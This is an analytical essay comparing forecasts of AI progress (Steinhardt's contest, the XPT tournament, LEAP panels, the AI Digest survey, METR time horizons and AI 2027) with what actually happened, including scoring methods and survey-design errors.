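The size of the MATH miss was partly due to luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on June 30, 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published one day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. The MMLU result did not depend on such close timing, since DeepMind's Chinchilla model had set that record in March.

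Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were to blame rather than the pace of progress. The prizes were small, and the website limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may have made them look more confident than they were. But forecasters who were not constrained by this limit did no better on MATH. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who entered the contest, said the limit had not affected his MATH forecast, which missed by even more than the group's. He thought wider distributions might have saved the MMLU forecast. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using a tool without the limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3% by then, and Minerva reached that score in 2022.

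Steinhardt thought AI researchers would probably have done worse. In 2021 he had been surprised by how fast the forecasters expected MATH scores to rise, and he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. This evidence is anecdotal, since no researchers had registered predictions that he could score.

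### The second round

Steinhardt therefore registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He and his students spent an hour on them in July 2022, and *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* explains their reasoning about MATH.

They first extrapolated the trend from March 2021 to June 2022, when the best score rose by about 2.9 points a month. At that pace, it would reach 85% a year later. But progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a big jump, so they also calculated the score at 60% of that pace, which was 71%. They then listed ways to improve on Minerva, such as training on more data or choosing better among several attempted answers, and estimated how many points each might add, which also gave 71%. They allowed a 12% chance that nobody would make significant progress. Steinhardt then raised his median to 73% because he had been too cautious before and the Metaculus crowd was at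 74%.

| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| No change since 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind's median in July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

This time the trend forecast for MATH was about 15 points too high, and the no-change forecast was 19 points too low. Steinhardt did much better than either. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* he judges that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better still. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly on MMLU, where GPT-4's score was far outside the range they had expected.

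He also checked whether his reasoning had been right. The new MATH record came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics problems, and most of the sources of improvement he had listed contributed to it. He had forgotten that larger models are usually also trained on more data. He had also overlooked that a new system can be weaker than its predecessor in some respect. GPT-4 received far less specialised mathematical training than Minerva had, and he thinks this lowered its score by about a point.

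Sarma and colleagues conclude from these posts that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence is thin. No researchers had entered scoreable forecasts in the first year, so there is no earlier calibration to compare with. The second-year forecasts came from Steinhardt himself, on two questions, and from the experts in the XPT, the tournament described next. The XPT had asked about 2024, which was still in the future in August 2023, so Steinhardt compared its answers with Metaculus's predictions for 2024 at the time.

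Even a simple benchmark question can lead to disputes about the rules. In the comments on Steinhardt's post, readers argued about GPT-4's score of 84.3% on MATH, which it had achieved with a tool that let it run code. One said the organisers had excluded calculators in early 2022, but another could find no such rule in the Metaculus question.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT)

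From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in one of these subjects. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists. Participants could revise their forecasts after each discussion.

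The tournament rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay a prize, so for the distant questions the organisers used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. They also gave prizes for well-argued explanations, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

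| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad question is the clearest case because it has a yes-or-no outcome. Under the Brier score, the superforecasters' penalty is (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95 and the experts' is (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84. Under the log score, the penalties are −ln 0.023 = 3.77 and −ln 0.086 = 2.45. Both groups did very badly, since an uninformed forecast of 50% would have received penalties of only 0.25 and 0.69. The gap between the groups is wider under the log score, as is usual with unlikely events.

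The MATH forecasts were low even though the participants had been warned. In the first stage, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best score would exceed 55% in 2024, apparently because they had not heard that Minerva had already reached 50%. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate progress again. The superforecasters' final probability for the score that AI actually reached was still below 10%.

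### Why the AI results are only part of the picture

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, and their typical accuracy would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

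The forecasts of climate technology, by contrast, were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

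In each of these cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore come from a general tendency of specialists to expect a lot from their own field, which happened to be right for AI in these years.

The two simple baselines, predicting no change and predicting that the trend would continue, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both baselines do well on such questions. The 38 questions together are therefore a weak test of whether people can foresee sudden changes like those that made the AI questions difficult.

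The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change baseline, but they did not beat the trend. Taking a median helps when some people guess too high and others too low, but it can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone shares, so combining forecasts did little to prevent the misses on AI.

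The organisers had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose views on the distant future deserved more trust. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. Short-run accuracy didn't settle the disagreement either, because its correlation with beliefs about long-run risk was close to zero for every risk the Institute examined.

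This is discouraging for LEAP's plan to learn about the long run from the most accurate near-term forecasters, but doesn't refute it. A score based on 38 questions, most of them not about AI, is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pushes a correlation towards zero even when a real connection exists.

### What four AI questions can establish about who forecasts best

Both groups expected slower progress on the four AI tests than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts on every one. How strongly this favours the experts depends on whether the four results are independent evidence.

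The four outcomes were not independent, because the same improvements in large language models raised several of the scores at once. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would be the product of their separate probabilities, which is about 1 in 500 on the experts' forecasts and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', a ratio of more than 60 in the experts' favour. If the four results had risen and fallen completely together, they would count as a single outcome, which the experts had considered two to four times as likely as the superforecasters had. The true strength of the evidence lies between these two figures, probably nearer the lower one.

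The number of AI experts who answered the benchmark questions may also have been small. Only nine gave a date for the arrival of advanced AI, compared with at least 32 superforecasters. If the benchmark group was about that size, replacing two or three experts could have noticeably changed its forecast.

Four successes for AI also can't show whether a forecaster understands the field or just always expects rapid progress. Telling the two apart would require questions on which AI falls short of expectations, like the one on altered images in Steinhardt's contest. The panels that began in 2025 have many more AI questions, and their first results are now available.

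The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The superforecasters will outscore the experts by less than 0.1 on the log score if he has not affirmed it, but the experts will outscore them by about 2.2 if he has.

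## Expert panels and yearly surveys scored in 2025 and 2026

LEAP has far more AI questions and AI specialists than the XPT had. Besides its experts and superforecasters, it surveys about 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom had already taken part in the institute's longer studies.

### How LEAP works

Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. Murphy and colleagues pay experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, and members of the public $8 per survey. Of the 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three waves, 277 answered the second, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The tenth wave closed on July 7, 2026.

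Participants also explain their forecasts in writing, and the first three waves produced 1.7 million words of these rationales, which can change how a forecast should be interpreted. In the fifth wave, LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many superforecasters expected an early win because they thought the test favoured AI, so their earlier median may not mean they were more impressed by AI than the other groups. Many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where access to data helps more than judgement. The organisers also test several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck.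 Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has a commercial reason to play down such a win, but these objections come from the participants' own rationales.

LEAP resolves some questions with outside data and others with its panellists' later answers. A question's exact wording can decide how it resolves. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models.

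### A share of votes reported as a probability

In its first wave, LEAP described three scenarios for AI in 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer by itself. LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues reported this in November 2025 as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked about the share of panellists.

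The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the report had mixed up three questions. The survey had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" progress, but the main text described the answers as the chance of rapid progress, and a footnote described them as the chance that the panel would choose "rapid". A share of votes differs from a probability, since someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain that she will win.

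The probability an expert gives to rapid progress can differ a lot from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". For example, an expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 34%. LEAP scores forecasts of this share by squared error, so answering 34% also gives the best expected score. Under the same assumptions about the panel, someone who answers 23% believes that rapid progress has only a 5% chance.

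Nobody knows which question people thought they were answering. The text was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it. By early December the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

The researchers defended asking about the panel's verdict because it can be scored, whereas people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid. They also said the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted both points but thought LEAP should also have asked for the probability directly. That seems right, since a survey can include a question that nobody can score.

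Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, some homes in 2030 have robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, while forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. LEAP offered no slower option, so the "slow" group would include anyone who thought AI had barely improved since 2025. The average expert expected 28% of panellists to choose "slow".

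### LEAP forecasts that people can already check

Most LEAP questions are still open, but AI progress has already exceeded some of the forecasts. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and has been a member of the panel since August 2025, collected several examples in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). In the table, the outcomes for FrontierMath, assisted work and both revenue figures come from Todd, and the rest come from the institute.

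| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 8, 2026 |
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI in 2025 | Experts 4% | 5.7% |
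| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

*FrontierMath* is a set of very hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was 19% when LEAP asked about it in summer 2025. Only 23% of experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, yet AI reached that score in little more than a year. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, corrected the problems in June 2026, and the main set now has 295. Errors in an answer key lower scores, so the corrections may account for part of the rise. However, the best score had already doubled to about 40% by the end of 2025.

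LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, has two published outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) gives 33%, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. GPT-5.2 reached this score after the survey closed on December 20. Todd gives 53% by the end of 2025, but doesn't name the model or the problem set. The problems change over time, so both figures could be correct.

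A reader's comment on the institute's post says the set had only 15 hard problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Eight of 15 would be 53%, so Todd's figure may come from another system on the same set, but this is only a guess. The 33% is safer to use because the institute says where it comes from. The institute also says the question will resolve at 33% or higher.

Each problem in a set of 15 is worth nearly seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. AI solved five, or 33%, which the experts had not expected until the end of 2030. Three extra problems were enough to put AI about five years ahead of their forecast.

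The record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos to its results on May 8, three days before the survey closed. Mythos's horizon was already longer than the public had forecast for the end of the year, and within half an hour of the other two forecasts. The final outcome depends partly on which models METR tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR measures some models well after their release and skips others entirely.

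*Assisted work.* The experts' forecast of 4% looks too low against the 2025 outcome of 5.7%, but it was double the outdated baseline that LEAP had shown them. Measured from the revised baseline of 4.1%, actual growth was only about 40%. The experts therefore underestimated the level and overestimated the growth, though this is uncertain because the range around the revised baseline includes the 2025 outcome.

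Experts forecast that AI would assist 8% of US work hours in 2027, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction market based on the LEAP question. Its traders gave roughly even odds that the share would be below 10%.

### Todd's comparison of the forecasters

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, that experts underestimated it less, and that for the most part only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. He also scored five of his own forecasts. In 2025 he forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and it passed both figures a year early. He also forecast a time horizon of six hours by the end of 2026 and $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies, and 12% of work with AI assistance by 2027. By his count, two of the five forecasts were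 much too slow, and the other three are within his stated ranges.

Todd's main claim about benchmarks agrees with the view of the Forecasting Research Institute, which wrote after GPT-5.2's result that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. But Todd's list is one panellist's selection. LEAP asked 18 questions in its first three waves alone, and he doesn't score the ones about drug sales, electricity use and self-driving taxis. He notes that most forecasters rightly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

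Checking forecasts before their deadlines also exposes those that were too low but not those that were too high. A record score on a fixed test never falls, so a forecast is known to be too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until its deadline. Of the five questions in the table, only the one on assisted work has reached its deadline. Todd thinks his revenue forecast may turn out to be too high, but nobody can know before the end of the year.

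The institute's figures don't fully support Todd's ranking either. Across the first three waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts, but they expected more on time horizons. The median superforecaster expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. The public forecast a three-hour horizon by the end of 2026, which Todd describes as what most people expected. He writes that AI reached it in April, but the institute dates the result to May 8, when it was still just short of what experts and superforecasters had predicted.

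### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest, a project that explains AI progress to a general audience, ran an open survey around the start of 2025 that asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. Most of the 421 participants found it through X or the project's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of all participants expected HLMI by 2030, so the group expected much faster progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

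Epoch AI analysed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

| Question | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
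| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | Too high |

These forecasters did much better on benchmarks than those in Steinhardt's contest or the XPT, though partly by luck. Early in the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median after it was about 10% too high. The overall forecast was nearly perfect partly because these two errors cancelled out. Metaculus hosted the same question as *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by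 December 31st 2025?*, and its 22 forecasters ended with a forecast of 42.4%.

The o3 announcement also raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified, to 71.7%. A forecast of no further change from that point would have missed the final score by about nine points, while the median forecast missed it by about seven. OSWorld is hard to judge because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July, so the scores at the start and end of the year come from largely different tests.

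Some forecasts for Cybench were too low because forecasters thought high scores on a hacking test might attract scrutiny, so AI labs would avoid publishing them. Other forecasters expected the test to be hard and didn't extend the existing trend.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together were already at about $6.4 billion. Many people also expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

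The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity level would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same rise for model autonomy, and a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% every time. (A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped that category.)

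About a third of participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did contain it, which is close to the intended 80%. For revenue, only 58% did, so participants were more overconfident about revenue than about benchmark scores.

Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate. AI Digest has since opened a survey for 2026, and most of its forecasts can only be scored after the year ends.

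### Long-range forecasts that nobody can score yet

In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how likely it was that more than half of its panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system has to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote in the institute's post mentions the "top human performance" instead, which is a higher standard than the 90th percentile.)

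The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047, and experts put the chance at 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). A rough calculation suggests their overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, although it combines medians of separate answers.

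The experts' date is later than 2042, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in AI Impacts' most recent survey of researchers, even though HLMI includes physical tasks and should be harder to achieve. The two surveys used different people, questions and methods, any of which could explain the gap.

LEAP has also tracked how panellists' views change by asking them twice to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Over nine months, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times. Among superforecasters it rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half of the gap between the groups. These changes were modest compared with how badly experts had underestimated AI's performance on FrontierMath.

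The two newest waves ask for separate forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. With slow progress, the median expert gives a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. With rapid progress, the figure is 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports that the median expert expects US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress, compared with 79 now. The median expert also expects rapid progress to raise annual economic growth in advanced economies to 5% in 2050, from about 2% in the past two decades. Researchers can score only the forecasts for the scenario that happens, so the estimated effect of faster progress will remain untested.

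The question about a Millennium Prize Problem, to which the median expert gave 60%, may resolve much sooner than its 2040 deadline. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven such problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one of them when LEAP asked. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to another, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He now thinks it probably has, but says formal validation could take several years.

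## Forecasts made by extending trends and writing scenarios

LEAP's experts give numerical forecasts and can reach them by any method. Other forecasters extend a series of measurements, or write a detailed story of the coming years that readers can check against events. Both approaches make the assumptions explicit, so it is easier to find out why a forecast failed.

### How METR turns test runs into a time horizon

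*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon using 170 tasks, mostly from software work. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. A longer one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

To time the tasks, skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so one very slow person has less influence than in an ordinary average. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) The professionals were new to each problem. On issues in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, so a "one-hour task" may take an insider only a few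 minutes.

An AI system then attempts every task several times. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve to that decline:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success rate of one half. For 80% success, (*t*/*h*)^*β* must equal 1/4, so if *β* is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

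For the models in the original study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a wider gap for that model, with an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, almost eleven times shorter than its 50% horizon. When the gap is this wide, a model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so it sometimes completes very long tasks but still fails a fair number of short ones.

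### One year of extrapolation, checked

Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates and found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. If *H*₀ is the horizon at the start and *d* the doubling time, the horizon after *t* days is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ · 2^(*t*/*d*).

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and its horizon is 60 minutes on METR's revised set of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later. Three doubling times give very different forecasts for that day:

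| Doubling time | Models behind it | Forecast for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | about 190 minutes |
| 143 days | 2024 only | about 320 minutes |
| 89 days | 2024 to late 2025 | about 890 minutes |

METR's current value for Opus 4.6 is 719 minutes, just under 12 hours. Extending the long-run trend gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of almost four, while extending the 89-day rate gave one that was about a quarter too high.

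Of the two rates, only the 207-day one was a real forecast. METR (2026) calculated the 89-day rate in January 2026, when most of the year in question was over and its results were part of the data. Kwa and colleagues had also noticed the faster pace of the 2024 models, but *METR Time Horizons* notes that the evidence for a speed-up consisted of only six data points at first. A forecast based on those points would have been more accurate, though still not close.

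METR also changed its method between the two measurements. It first put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours (870 minutes), almost exactly what the 89-day rate predicted, but the estimate fell in March 2026 when METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The 60-minute estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet predates the correction, so the comparison is approximate. The uncertainty in the Opus 4.6 estimate itself is much larger. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the 89-day forecast but not the 207-day one.

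The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and removed some flawed ones. On the new set, the measured horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This steepened the trend since 2023, cutting its doubling time from 165 days to 131, even though the models had not changed. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

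These differences grow when forecasters look further ahead. A month of work is 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings beyond Opus 4.6's horizon. AI would reach a one-month horizon in January 2027 if the horizon doubles every 89 days, in June 2027 if it doubles every 131 days, and in February 2028 if it doubles every 196 days. Kwa and colleagues' simple extrapolation in 2025 gave a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

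### Why the measure fails above 16 hours

Nobody can currently say whether AI is on course for any of those dates. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate the 50% point, but Opus 4.6 already solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, according to Understanding AI. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that it completed 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the 50% point lies beyond most of the tasks, and a small change in the results can move it by many hours. METR has therefore warned since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

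Task lengths are least reliable for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated how long the others take. Making new tasks this long is slow and expensive because several professionals would each have to spend days or weeks on the same problem.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

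Part of the rapid growth since 2024 happened in this easy stretch, because the best models of early 2024 had horizons of a few minutes. But it can't explain the growth in the year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, when the horizon doubled about every 97 days, because both models were already past that stretch.

### Epoch's index as a second trend

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one score (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). It uses item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers from the same results. This lets Epoch AI compare models that were never run on the same tests and add harder benchmarks when old ones saturate. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that a point on the index, unlike an hour of human work, has no meaning outside it.

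In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI calculated that the best score on an index of AI capabilities rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. Publicly released models have since improved steadily at about that rate, with no second acceleration. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and at 15 points a year the best score would reach about 166 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 167.

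Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes internal tests and unreleased models. This version jumped with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the estimated acceleration depends heavily on where the new trend is assumed to start. Starting it at Opus 4.5 gives a rise in Anthropic's rate of progress from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. Starting it one model later, at Opus 4.6, gives a rise to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3, though this estimate depends almost entirely on one new model.

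### From biological anchors to year-by-year scenarios

METR's trend has no obvious endpoint, because nobody knows what horizon an AI needs before it can replace a researcher. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to derive an endpoint from biology. Her report on *biological anchors* estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She then asked when someone could afford to train one, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets.

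Her anchors ranged from about 10²⁴ operations, the computation a human brain performs while growing up, to about 10⁴¹, the computation of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. In between were estimates based on training a neural network with roughly the brain's processing power. Weighting them all gave a median date of about 2050.

Two years later Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She had come to think that an AI able to automate AI research might be enough, which is a less demanding requirement, and she had seen scaling continue to work. Neither date can be scored yet because transformative AI has not arrived. The revision shows how much the forecast depended on the choice of endpoint and anchor, which could move the answer by decades, while the cost of computing was fairly easy to project.

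Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) instead forecast AI progress through a year-by-year story. He and his later co-authors credit it with anticipating models that reason step by step, US restrictions on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero reached the top tenth of an online league in November 2022. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into rival blocs, a prediction that is hard to grade.

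A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, because each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely. Readers can still ask whether events are moving in the direction it describes, and how fast.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three others published in April 2025, makes dated predictions that can be checked. In its scenario, an AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best AI researchers in August, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. Kokotajlo's median forecast at publication was 2028, so the scenario was somewhat early even by his estimate.

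In early 2026 the authors judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70–90%. When the scenario came out, it placed superhuman programming 23 months away. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in about March 2028, and at 90% after just under 26 months, around the end of May 2027. These dates assume a steady pace, whereas in the scenario AI speeds up its own development.

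The authors also graded their own work and had some discretion over which measures to count. Their grades show that progress was slower overall than the scenario predicted, but that the scenario was much closer to events than most of the benchmark forecasts from 2021 and 2022.

### How the AI Futures dates moved

The scenario's writers, now working as the AI Futures Project, replaced its forecasting model in December 2025. The new model put full automation of programming about three years later than the old one, mainly because the writers now expected less speed-up from AI that could do only part of the research. In April 2026, after measured time horizons grew faster than expected, they moved their dates about a year and a half earlier.

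By August each author had a separate forecast for the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

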